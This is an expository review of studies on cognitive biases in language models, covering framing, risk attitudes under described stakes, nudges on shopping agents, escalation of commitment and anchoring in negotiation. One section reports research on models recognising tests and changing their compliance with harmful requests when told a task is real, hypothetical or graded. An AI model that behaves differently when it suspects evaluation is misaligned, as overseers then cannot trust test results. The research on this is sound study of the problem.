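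Reasoning made the models in *Sparks of Rationality* more consistent in their choices between gambles, but Qwen3-4B set its selling prices below its buying prices even though it was reasoning. A model can use arithmetic to check that two descriptions of a gamble are equivalent, but not to work out the value of a mug it will never use.

Instructions to act as an expert are the weakest analogue, because they add no knowledge or practice. All of Malberg and colleagues' scenarios cast the model as a manager of some kind, and the models were still biased. But the study didn't include the same questions without the role, so we can't tell whether the role made any difference. A role can strongly affect choices. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act as a frightened person, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. In their example, the model reasoned that the gamble was worth more, then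 turned it down because the user wanted to see fear. A model told to be a seasoned trader may likewise produce its idea of how a trader would choose, which could remove a bias or add one.

There is little evidence on the newest models, especially about ownership. The models that Tak and colleagues asked for prices are much weaker than the strongest systems of late 2026, and so are the six in Chandramouli and Gernand's framing test.

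### Models may recognise the experiment

The disease problem has been in textbooks for decades, usually together with the results. A model trained on many copies of it may answer from memorized accounts of the experiment, which could make the measured bias too large or too small.

A model can have a bias and still answer a familiar problem correctly because it has learned the answer. Suri and colleagues first tried the best-known conjunction problem, in which people judge that Linda, a former student activist, is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. ChatGPT consistently made the same mistake. Suri described this in a widely read social media post, and the next day ChatGPT answered correctly. The researchers suspected that ChatGPT's developers had corrected the answer, so they wrote new problems for their study.

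Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested for the effect of memory by comparing classic problems with edited versions. They studied Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. It solved the original conjunction problem in all 500 trials and got the edited one wrong in all 500, with over 94% confidence. Memory of the original is an obvious explanation, but sensitivity to presentation may also have contributed. Across 30 other conjunction problems, Jev broke the conjunction rule in 54% of its answers, and its accuracy varied greatly with the wording and the order of the options. Editing a problem did not always cause errors, as Jev solved every adapted puzzle in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test.

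Recognizing a problem could also create a bias, if the model has learned how people usually respond to it. On a classic framing problem, Jev chose the sure option in every answer under the gain wording and in 97% under the loss wording. However, the loss wording raised the probability it gave the gamble by 34 points on average, from roughly 5% to roughly 40%, which was rarely enough to change its choice. On the edited problem, the loss wording lowered that probability by 11 points. The human pattern therefore appeared only in the version that Jev could have seen before. But with only one edited problem, some other feature of the new story may have caused the reversal.

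Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, show that models can pick up a bias from research about it. They gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B the abstract of one of three reviews of loss aversion, then offered them a series of even bets. The reviews estimated that people weigh losses 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as heavily as gains. The models showed more loss aversion when the review reported more, even though the text presented it as a bias. The researchers told the models to answer using only the information provided, so some of this effect may come from following that instruction. Reading a paper in the prompt also differs from being trained on it along with billions of other documents.

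Chandramouli and Gernand's results are less exposed to this problem because three of their four stories are not the famous one. But all four have the same structure, with 600 units at risk and a sure option that saves a third. A model could recognise that pattern in a story about a wildfire as easily as in one about an epidemic.

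## Do models choose differently when told that the stakes are large or real?

Researchers can describe higher stakes to a model or carry out a real consequence, but they can't simply pay it more, because it has no bank account. The described stakes may be a payoff, such as $10 million, or an effect on a user or on the model itself, such as extra computing power. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues carried out a consequence in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) by making models perform whichever task they had chosen. A story in which the model steers a runaway trolley is hypothetical, however vivid, because nothing happens after the model answers. Most studies only describe the stakes, so they test whether models respond to being told about consequences.

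### Measuring caution

The most detailed evidence comes from *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), which offered models choices between a guaranteed amount and a 50/50 gamble. In the basic version, the gamble gave 20 tokens (imaginary points) or nothing, so its expected value was 10 tokens. The guaranteed amount ranged from 5 to 15 tokens, and each model faced every choice 50 times.

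From these answers, Mikaelson and colleagues estimated the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a chooser values as much as the gamble. They fitted a curve to the share of sure choices and found where it crossed 50%. A model with a certainty equivalent of 8 tokens gives up 2 tokens of expected value to avoid the risk. Its risk premium is

$$\frac{10-8}{10} = 20\%$$

A risk-neutral model takes the gamble when the sure amount is 9 tokens and refuses it when the sure amount is 11. At 10, it has no preference. If it always takes the sure 10 tokens, its score is 9.5, halfway between 9 and 10, so 9.5 counts as neutral in this test.

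### Newer models react less to rewording

Mikaelson and colleagues first checked whether trivial changes to the question altered the answer. They tested fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, changing the order of the options, the answer format, whether the model saw all the sure amounts together, and whether it explained its reasoning. The answers of newer and larger models generally varied less, and they were closer to risk neutral. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

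Four recent models then answered almost 70 versions of the prompt. Some versions replaced "50%" with "5 in 10 times" or gave the instructions in the style of a detective novel. Others added a sentence, such as "It is a Tuesday." For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, the certainty equivalent moved by less than a hundredth of a token across most versions. For Claude Opus 5, it moved by about 0.9 tokens, and switching between listing the sure amounts together and presenting them one at a time moved it by almost 1.5.

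Opus 5 was the least stable of the four models in Mikaelson and colleagues' study. They write at one point that it was substantially more stable than the other three, but their figures measure spread, so a larger number means less stability, as they confirm in their appendix.

Two of the added sentences were "The Tokens are hypothetical" and "The Tokens are real and will be tallied across rounds." Comparing the results for these two would have directly tested whether models choose differently when told that a payoff is real. Mikaelson and colleagues instead report a single range for all the added sentences, after leaving out the fifth of the results that differed most. That range could therefore miss a strong effect from a few sentences about stakes.

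None of the rewordings described the same outcome as a gain in one version and a loss in another, so a model could be perfectly stable in this test and still show a large framing effect.

### Larger sums make some models more cautious

To test the effect of large sums, Mikaelson and colleagues used gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. Four models became more cautious as the sums grew:

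| Model | Risk premium at $10 | Risk premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |

At the largest stakes, Sonnet 5 would accept about $7.6 million for certain instead of a gamble that pays $5 million or $15 million. The prompt stated the gamble's expected value, so an arithmetic mistake is an unlikely explanation. Two smaller open models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at all stakes.

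Holt and Laury found that people became much more cautious with large real prizes but changed little with large imaginary ones. The four models reacted to imaginary money somewhat as people react to real money. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing human choices from their training data, or that safety training has made them more careful when more is at stake. Either could be true even if the models don't believe that anyone will be paid.

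A separate test used bets with expected values from $4 to $200. On bets that paid either nothing or double the expected value, GLM-5.2's risk premium rose from 31% to 68% over this range. Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 15% to 38%, although Llama had hardly reacted to a much larger increase in stakes in the other test. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed risk-neutral. The two tests differed in their prompts and in how far apart the prizes were, and either difference may explain why Llama reacted in only one of them. A single test therefore doesn't reliably show whether a model will be more careful with larger sums.

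### Tokens that buy something

Mikaelson and colleagues also told models what the tokens were for. They first asked nine models to choose for themselves, for a person or for another AI in the same gamble, which had an expected value of 10 tokens, without giving the tokens any use. In the second version, an AI's final number of tokens would determine either how much extra computing power it received or how strongly "steering" would push its future answers towards helpful behaviour. For a person, each token was worth $10.

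The table gives each model's certainty equivalent when the tokens had no use, and how much it changed when they had a use. A negative change means the model became more cautious, and a dagger marks statistical significance.

| Model | For itself, no use | Computing power | Steering | For a person, no use | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | −0.51† | −1.06† | 7.98 | −0.10 |
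| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 9.48 | −0.25† |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.50 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.10 | −0.67† |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | −0.10 | −0.45† | 9.46 | −0.35† |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | −0.29† | −0.73† | 7.76 | +0.39† |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | −0.14 | −0.20 | 8.34 | +0.02 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | −0.06 | −0.32† | 9.58 | +0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 0.00 | unusable | 9.50 | −0.10† |

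Eight of the nine models responded to at least one consequence, though GLM-5.2 did so only when choosing for another AI. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to none. Across all comparisons, including those for another AI, 20 changes passed the statistical test, 18 of them towards caution.

Most of these changes were small. Only two of the 18 were larger than one token, the step between neighbouring sure amounts. Both came from Opus 5 when the tokens controlled steering. When Opus 5 chose for itself, steering raised its risk premium from 9% to about 20%.

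The statistical test accounts for chance variation when a model answers the same prompt repeatedly, but not for the effect that adding a sentence could have regardless of its content. Opus 5's certainty equivalent moved by about 0.9 tokens when only the style or layout of the prompt changed, so its 0.51-token shift when computing power was at stake could be a response to the new wording rather than to the stakes. This objection is weaker for Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose certainty equivalent barely moved when the prompt was reworded but moved by 0.67 tokens when a person stood to receive money.

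The reason for the extra caution is also unclear. A model might value the first few units of computing power more than later ones, and would then prefer a sure amount even if it didn't dislike risk. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate these two explanations.

Five of the nine models were more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves, even when the tokens had no use. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent, for example, was 9.60 for itself and 7.76 for a person. The models were instructed to estimate the person's preferences, so they may have been predicting human caution rather than taking extra care because a person was involved.

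### Realistic stories

Mikaelson and colleagues then replaced the bare gambles with 13 short stories about decisions such as choosing a crop during a drought or a treatment for a disease. Most models stayed close to risk neutral in most stories. Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six stories. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly cautious in only one, about a teachers' pension fund.

In the pension story, one fund offers a fixed return, while the other has an even chance of returning 12% or 2% a year for a decade. The second fund's average return is 7%, which Mikaelson and colleagues treat as the neutral point. But over the decade a dollar grows to $3.11 at 12% and to $1.22 at 2%. These average $2.16, the same as a steady 8% return would produce. A model that maximises the expected final sum should therefore take the risky fund even against a sure 7.5%. Adding realistic detail to a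 story can make the neutral choice depend on which quantity the model averages.

In another story, an AI chooses between making 14% of its decisions without human review and taking a gamble with equal chances of 80% and 10%. The gamble's expected value is 45%, yet Opus 5 took the certain 14%. It wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake and that oversight could catch its errors. If that explanation is accurate, the choice reveals little about its attitude to risk, because a chooser that doesn't want more autonomy has no reason to gamble for it.

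Context had less influence on newer models than on older ones. Mikaelson and colleagues compared two generations from seven model families, using both the stories and the token gambles. They predicted each choice from how the model treated bare gambles of the same size and spread. Context shifted the choice in 65 of 131 usable cases for the older models and 43 of 141 for the newer ones. In four families, including GPT and Gemini, the newer model's choices differed from the predictions in at most one case.

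Claude Opus 5.5 did not fit this trend towards stability. Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the main analysis because it refused so many calls, apparently due to a safety filter. It refused every time it had to choose tokens for itself, even when the tokens had no use. In the autonomy story, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first.

### Does calculation explain the stability?

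Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are more stable because they increasingly calculate expected value and act on the result. The result is the same whether the probability is written as "50%" or "5 in 10 times". In support of this, older models were closer to neutral when they were shown all the sure amounts together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

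However, older models could usually calculate expected value correctly. In most of the models compared, at least 93% of the answers that went against expected value had stated an expected value, and that value was rarely wrong. Older models more often chose according to the story instead of the expected value. Among GPT answers that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. This evidence comes from the models' written explanations, which may not reflect what determined their choices.

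A model can also be stable without maximising expected value. In some additional stories, a bad outcome triggered a definite event, such as the closure of a bridge. Models chose cautiously here and hardly changed their answers when the wording changed. Their answers varied more with the wording when a story gave only quantities and left open whether to maximise them. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore tentatively propose that stability comes from having one clear rule, whether that is "maximise the average" or "never let the bridge close".

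Models can be cautious even when they don't need to calculate anything. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models had to answer with a single unit of text, so they couldn't write out their working. A risk-neutral model would only need to pick the higher return, but all twelve were risk averse. Moving an option within the list could also change how strongly a model favoured it. Investment questions may lead models to draw on financial advice in their training data, which could also explain why otherwise neutral models were cautious in the pension story.

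A model that always maximised expected value could still show framing and endowment effects, because the options in the disease problem have the same expected value and the calculation doesn't determine how much a mug is worth.

### Promising to pay a model

Promised rewards might reduce careless errors if they made models try harder. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artificial Effort* on 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, including sums, small Sudoku puzzles and counting zeros in a grid. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each set of instructions. Average accuracy was 68.1% when models were told there was no pay and 68.6% when they were promised $0.50 for each correct answer. Telling the models that they were human participants made no difference either.

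With 3,680 answers in each condition, the margin of error on this half-point difference is, by a rough calculation, about 2 points either way. A large average benefit is therefore unlikely. The tasks also left room for improvement, since average accuracy was only 25% on Sudoku and 27% on counting zeros.

Belotti and colleagues explain the result by saying that a model can't adjust its effort, because each query triggers a fixed computation. This is doubtful for models that reason in writing, since they can write more or less before answering. The experiment may also have hidden the benefit of extra reasoning, because the researchers set models with adjustable reasoning to "high" from the start and counted any response longer than 2,048 tokens (units of text) as wrong.

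Wording can change how much a model writes. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks worded as an exam and as an ordinary request. The exam wording lengthened its reasoning by hundreds of characters, sometimes more than a thousand, with little or no consistent gain in accuracy. Some of the exam prompts asked the model to show its work, which accounts for part of the increase. The students in Nairobi similarly spent longer on questions with a large bonus, but mostly did no better.

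A promised reward can influence which task a model picks without consistently improving its work. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) told five older models that completing a task would earn them $1,000. The models reported more motivation and chose the rewarded task more often, but they did not perform consistently better. Telling them the work was pointless reliably made their answers worse. The models had to do the task they chose, but the money was only promised.

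### Calling a task real or hypothetical

The most direct comparison of real and hypothetical wording concerns safety rather than money. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave an eight-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 2,587 pairs of prompts. Each pair presented the same task once as real and once as hypothetical. The model refused outright 16.5% of the "real" versions and 10.7% of the "hypothetical" ones.

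Compliance was nearly the same for the real versions (11.2%) and the hypothetical ones (11.4%). As refusals fell, the share of answers classed as ambiguous rose from 72.1% to 77.6%. Because most answers were ambiguous, the result depends heavily on how Nayan and colleagues distinguished ambiguous answers from refusals.

Nayan and colleagues also gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests without an introduction and 12.2% when the introduction said the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical hardly changed the average, though it raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model, Qwen2-7B. Another language model classified the answers for these results. When the researchers classified the answers by keywords instead, the effect of the "real" wording almost disappeared.

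Saying a grader would assess the response reduced average compliance to 13.2%, almost as much as saying the situation was real. A model that becomes more careful after reading "this is real" may therefore be responding to the stakes, or giving the answer a tester would want because the prompt resembles a test.

### Why suspicion of a test matters

A model's suspicion that it is being tested could also hide an effect of stakes. If a prompt says that tokens will buy computing power and the model's choices don't change, the model may be indifferent to computing power, or it may treat the promise as part of an experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol's constant answers fit both explanations. A label meant to change only the stakes can also change suspicion. In the small DeepSeek model, the "hypothetical" label raised the share of reasoning texts with signs of test awareness from 1.7% to 3.9%.

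Researchers can't easily measure a model's suspicion that it is being tested and subtract the effect. Nayan and colleagues asked 37 open models to tell test conversations from ordinary ones, and 24 did better than chance. Given one conversation of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 71% of the time, compared with 82% for people and 50% for guessing. On prompts that separated the format of a test from its purpose, the best score fell to 62%. Much of the models' apparent ability to detect tests therefore came from recognising their usual format.

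A model's internal activity may still encode that it is in a test even when its output shows no suspicion. Rewording made one model's answers about its situation worse than chance, but a simple classifier could still read the correct answer almost perfectly from the model's internal activity.

Nayan and colleagues also changed this activity directly in Llama-3.1-8B, without altering the prompt. The model became less likely to comply with harmful requests when they pushed the activity towards the pattern for ordinary use, and more likely when they pushed it towards the pattern for tests. But models had complied less when told in the prompt that a grader would assess them. Researchers therefore can't correct for suspicion by assuming that it always makes models more careful.

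### More caution is not less bias

These experiments measured how stakes affect caution, accuracy or refusals. None tested whether stakes change the size of a framing or endowment effect. Such a test would have to vary both the stakes and the wording, as Fitzgerald argues about studies of people.

Suppose a model's certainty equivalent for the 20-token gamble is 9 tokens when the prompt describes gains and 11 when it describes losses, a framing effect of 2 tokens. If the tokens start to buy computing power and the two figures fall to 8 and 10, the model has become more cautious but is just as biased. If they fall to 8.5 and 9.5, it has become more cautious and its framing effect has halved. A researcher who used only the gain wording, as in the token gambles, would see greater caution in both cases but couldn't tell whether the framing effect had changed.

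Ahmed and colleagues found a similar shift in caution when they varied what the prompt praised. Prompts that praised caution led GPT-OSS-20B to hedge more and make fewer confident mistakes, while prompts that praised competence made its answers shorter and riskier. The prompts mainly changed which errors the model made, though praising caution modestly improved accuracy when the model reasoned at length.

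Higher stakes could make the framing effect look weaker just by making a model more cautious. If the model already chooses the sure option nearly every time under the gain wording, extra caution would raise that choice mainly under the loss wording, which would narrow the gap between the two. The cards in Chandramouli and Gernand's test could have narrowed the gap in the same way.

Comparing certainty equivalents instead of percentages would largely avoid this problem. A researcher could tell a model that it holds 20 tokens and offer it a choice between a sure option and a gamble that keeps either all of them or none. The sure option could read "keep 10" in one version and "lose 10" in the other, and the researcher would vary the number until the model switches. Repeating both versions with worthless tokens and with tokens that buy computing power would show whether the described stakes change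 the framing effect. Asking for buying and selling prices under the same two conditions would show whether they change the endowment effect.

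## Do biases weaken when models act as agents?

A language model acts as an agent when it uses tools or works over several steps, for example by browsing an online shop and adding an item to the basket. It might then be less biased than when it answers a single question, because it can gather details before deciding. But it also reads far more text than a survey question contains, and sellers write much of that text to influence readers.

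Most experiments on agents test nudges rather than gain and loss wordings. A nudge changes how options appear, for example by preselecting one, but not the options themselves. The evidence is fairly new. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) points out that WebShop and VisualWebArena, two established tests of shopping agents, measure whether an agent completes its task, not how text the seller controls changes its preferences.

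### Shopping in a browser

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials, most of them in a simulated online store. The agent had two product pages open in separate tabs, could click and scroll, and had to add the better product to the basket. Software altered the pages before the agent read them, for example by adding "This product is a best seller!" below one product's name or by making the two prices equal.

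The products in each pair came from the same category and had similar prices and ratings. Thirty people also made 1,500 choices from the same pairs. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen. The last column covers pairs with equal prices and ratings, which the people did not see.

| | Viewed first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Persuasive line | Persuasive line, equal pairs |
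|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 | 47 | 33 | 37 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | −10 | 34 | 32 | 31 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 62 | 25 | 13 | 53 |
| o3 | 13 | 78 | 15 | 8 | 48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 | 65 | 30 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 89 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| People | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 | |

The four features moved people's choices by about 7 points on average, regardless of direction. Every model's choices moved more, from about 13 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 31 for Claude Sonnet 4.

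That average includes sensible responses as well as biased ones. The user asked only for the better product, so an agent has good reason to pick the cheaper or higher-rated of two similar items. Price and ratings account for nearly two-thirds of Claude Sonnet 4's total. If we average only the effects of order and persuasive text, people still score about 7 points, but Llama 4 Maverick scores 3 and GPT-5 Nano scores 2. The other 15 models stay above the human sample, GPT-5 Mini only narrowly.

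Some of the persuasive lines also carry information. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" halves the price of each item, so it isn't strictly a nudge. The most effective line was a claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site. A shopper who believes that claim has some evidence about the product's quality.

Viewing order is the cleanest test because it carries no information about the products. It had a statistically significant effect on only four models in the ordinary pairs, but on 13 when the ratings were equal, usually in favour of the product the agent viewed second. The effect of the persuasive lines also grew, from 13 to 53 points for GPT-5 when both ratings and prices matched. Many agents therefore respond modestly to a superficial cue when they have a better reason to choose, and strongly when they don't. The disease problem's options are also evenly matched, so it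 can't show how much a cue matters when there is a better reason to choose. The human sample saw only the ordinary pairs, so we can't tell whether people would also respond more strongly to the persuasive lines when ratings and prices matched.

A single sentence about the user could greatly change the effect of the persuasive lines. In a smaller test with six models, Cherep and colleagues told the agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, and the effect nearly vanished. When told that the user valued such recommendations highly, the agents almost always followed the line and largely ignored price and ratings. The agents may have been using the cues to fill a gap in their instructions. If so, users can easily correct the behavior, but only if they think to say what they don't care about.

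A bias is easier to call harmful when it leads an agent to choose an option that can't do the job. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) studied agents that choose software tools from a registry where each provider writes its own description. When two listings were identical, agents picked the first about 72 percentage points more often than the second. This did no harm, because either tool would do. But praise in a description led some agents to choose tools whose stated numeric limit was too small for the task. Putting the limits in structured fields helped agents find a capable tool, but sales text beside those fields reduced or erased the benefit.

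### Keeping what is already selected

Defaults are the closest thing to an endowment effect in these experiments. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, had 3,600 agents shop for a meal in a simulated online grocery. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and used the site through a browser. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories, such as tomatoes, bread and coffee, for a total of 21,600 choices.

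In one condition, the shop had already selected one product in each pair. In another, a label said that one product had the highest customer satisfaction in its category. In each condition, half of the agents saw the nudge on one set of products and half saw it on the other, so agents would choose the nudged product 50% of the time if the nudge had no influence.

| Share choosing the nudged product | No reasoning | High reasoning |
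|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Preselected | 92% | 86% |
| Satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

The 92% is close to the share of people who kept their item in Knetsch's swap test. Halimeh and colleagues also report that the agents responded more strongly to both nudges than people did in the experiment the study adapted.

Changing a default takes an extra action, which gives an agent a reason to keep it even without any attachment to it. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), agents often tried to finish in as few steps as possible. They stopped searching once they found an item they could justify, and they took fewer steps when a page displayed discount or bestseller badges. In a survey, typing "A" takes as much work as typing "B", so acting could create a bias that a single question would not reveal. A study could check this by requiring a click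 to keep the selected product as well as to replace it.

Reasoning weakened the effect of the default and strengthened the effect of the satisfaction label. Halimeh and colleagues explain this with dual-process theory, which divides human thought into fast, automatic thinking and slow, reflective thinking. They argue that reflection weakens a default because defaults work automatically, and strengthens a social cue like the label because the cue only works if the agent thinks about it. They conclude that reasoning changes how a website influences an agent but does not remove that influence.

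The same results can also be read more favorably. An agent that hasn't been told the user's preferences chooses better if it gives less weight to a preselected box, which gives little information about the tomatoes, and more to a satisfaction score, which is evidence of quality. Telling the two readings apart would require an experiment with a social cue unrelated to quality, or a highly rated product that is plainly wrong for the meal.

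The averages also hide large differences between models. High reasoning cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of the default from 84% to 48%, which eliminated the default effect. Reasoning increased how often models followed the satisfaction label most in smaller models such as GPT-5.4-mini, which went from following it 91% of the time to 99%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always followed the label even without reasoning, so its rate could not rise. Halimeh and colleagues did not predict these differences between larger and smaller models, and treat them as tentative.

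An agent that always accepts the default can still do well, as an earlier experiment with a plain text table shows. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, gave eight models a game that people had also played. Each basket holds hidden numbers of several prizes, and the player can pay 2 points to reveal a number before choosing a basket. If $p_k$ is the value of prize $k$ and $b_k$ the number of those prizes in the basket, the basket pays

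$$r = \sum_k p_k b_k$$

In half of the games, the player could first accept a default, which was always the basket with the most prizes in total. Suppose the default holds 6 A prizes and 5 B prizes, and another basket holds 9 A prizes and 1 B prize. If every prize is worth 15 points, the default is worth 165 points and the other basket 150. If A prizes are worth 28 points and B prizes 2, the default is worth 178 points and the other basket 254. The default is therefore a good choice when the prizes have similar values, but it can be a poor one when they don't.

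Without a default, people earned about 161 points and GPT-4o Mini earned 143, partly because it spent points revealing far too many numbers. With a default, people earned 175 points, while GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4o, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku all earned exactly 179.54, as would happen if all four accepted every default. The models were much easier to steer than people, and here that increased their earnings. Asking them to reason step by step, or showing them examples of human play, didn't remove this sensitivity. Moving from a table to a realistic shop doesn't seem to remove it either, though the two studies used different models and mostly different nudges.

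### Putting more money into a failing project

People often put more money into a failing project because they have already spent so much on it. Organisational researchers call this escalation of commitment. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, looked for it in OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. They adapted a classic experiment in which people escalated most when they had made the failing decision themselves.

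The model played a financial executive who invested $10 million in one of a company's two divisions. It then learned how that division had performed over five years, and split another $20 million between the two. If the division had done badly, the model gave it $4.65 million on average, compared with $14.41 million if it had done well. When a predecessor had made the failed investment, the model gave the division slightly more, $5.18 million. People show the reverse pattern and tend to give more after their own failed choice.

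In 500 trials as an adviser, the model also never backed a vice-president's plan to reinvest in a failing division. Other figures from the advisory test imply that the model supported moving money out of a failing division 12.6% of the time and out of a successful one 85.8% of the time, which would be terrible advice. The paper labels these figures as support for escalation, so they may reflect how the researchers coded the answers.

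Two instances of the model discussed a failing investment over three rounds of messages. When they were peers who had to decide jointly, they escalated their commitment in 249 of 251 cases (99.2%). When one was a vice-president with sole authority and the other an adviser, they did so in 115 of 249 cases (46.2%).

This is the most alarming result in the study, but it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The paper also reports 46.2% and 99.2% as each group's average allocation to the consumer division, but gives the overall average as 48.7%. Because the groups are nearly equal in size, those figures would produce an overall average of about 73%. The expected count in the accompanying statistical test is about 68 escalations per group, while the reported counts imply about 182. The comparison with the lone model is also loose, because Barkett and colleagues report dollar amounts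 for one and escalation rates for the other. Testing a lone model that reconsiders its decision over three rounds would show whether the cause is the second agent or just the longer discussion.

In the final experiment, the model made a single decision on its own, but in a role with much more personal pressure. It played a finance executive who had championed one division for more than two decades. The division was in decline, the executive's stock options depended on it, and the executive was going through a divorce and paying for a child's college education. On average, the model gave the division 68.95% of a $50 million budget. It gave at least 60% in 97.45% of the 2,000 trials.

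It is hard to call this a bias of the model. A person whose options depend on a division has a selfish reason to fund it, whatever she has already spent, and the prompt asked the model to weigh the choice as a leader facing sunk costs and concerned about reputation. A model that plays this role well will tend to escalate. Models can follow such roles closely. Qwen3-4B, for example, almost never gambled when it played a frightened person. Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split of the money but did not compare it with the same decision made without the personal history, so the effect of the role is unknown.

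The evidence is also weaker than the number of trials suggests. The paper's summary statistics imply that at least a quarter of the answers gave the division exactly 64.61% of the budget and at least another quarter gave it exactly 83.60%, so many trials were near copies. All four experiments used one model and fictional money. Still, they suggest that a model that shows little or no bias when deciding alone may show more when it has a history and colleagues.

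### Bargaining and bidding

Anchoring also persists when agents negotiate with each other. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had pairs of models negotiate prices for 161 items from online classified listings. In some runs, they instructed the seller to open with a price above its target. In one negotiation over an apartment, the buyer's target rent was $1,530 and the seller's was $2,550. The GPT-4o seller opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150 without the instruction, but opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450 with it.

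Takenami and colleagues scored each deal from the buyer's side, with 1 for the buyer's target price and 0 for an assumed maximum price. The average score of GPT-4o buyers fell from −0.04 to −0.41 when the seller used anchoring. Under the assumed maximum, that drop equals about a quarter of the gap between the two sides' target prices. Warning the buyer about the tactic raised its score only slightly, to −0.35.

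Reasoning helped some buyers more than others. Without a warning, QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, lost 0.26 points to anchoring, compared with 0.41 for Qwen2.5. With a warning, QwQ lost nothing. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 lost about as much as GPT-4o without a warning (0.40 versus 0.38 points) but less with one (0.20 versus 0.32).

A high opening price is an ordinary bargaining tactic that can work without distorting anyone's judgment. A buyer who always meets the seller halfway will pay more when the seller starts higher, even if her opinion of the apartment never changes. Bargaining tactics can't explain the Nairobi students' results, because their anchors came from the last digit of a phone number. In the apartment negotiations, asking the buyer for a private valuation before and after the opening offer would help separate bias from tactics. GPT-4o buyers reported slightly higher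 satisfaction after paying the higher prices, possibly because they had talked the seller down further, so their reported satisfaction was a poor guide to how well they had done.

Auctions offer a firmer benchmark. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested models in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. As with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, a bidder does best to bid exactly what the item is worth to her, so researchers can measure any departure from that value in dollars. The item was worth between $0 and $49 to each of three bidders. The four models in the main test, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, bid $2.67 too little on average.

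Of these experiments, only this one used gain, loss and endowment wordings, and they made little consistent difference. Models underbid by $2.51 when the prompt described outcomes as gains, by $3.44 when it gave them a starting sum and described outcomes as losses from it, and by $3.40 when it described payment as a deduction from an endowment. A prompt that compared willingness to accept with willingness to pay reduced the error to $2.17. None of these changes in error size was statistically reliable after correction for the number of tests.

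The models had plenty of room to bid better or worse, so a ceiling effect alone doesn't explain the small effects. Their written plans suggest another reason. The most common plan was to bid slightly below the item's value to keep a profit, which makes sense when winners pay their own bid but not in this auction. Calling the outcomes gains or losses doesn't correct that mistake. The test also provides little evidence about the endowment effect, because the bidders owned money and not the item for sale.

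Most of these wordings did more harm in a second task, in which models ranked schools and no strategy beat ranking them honestly. Models put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order with the standard instructions and about 12.6% with the prompt about selling and buying prices. That prompt may have been confusing because ranking schools doesn't involve prices.

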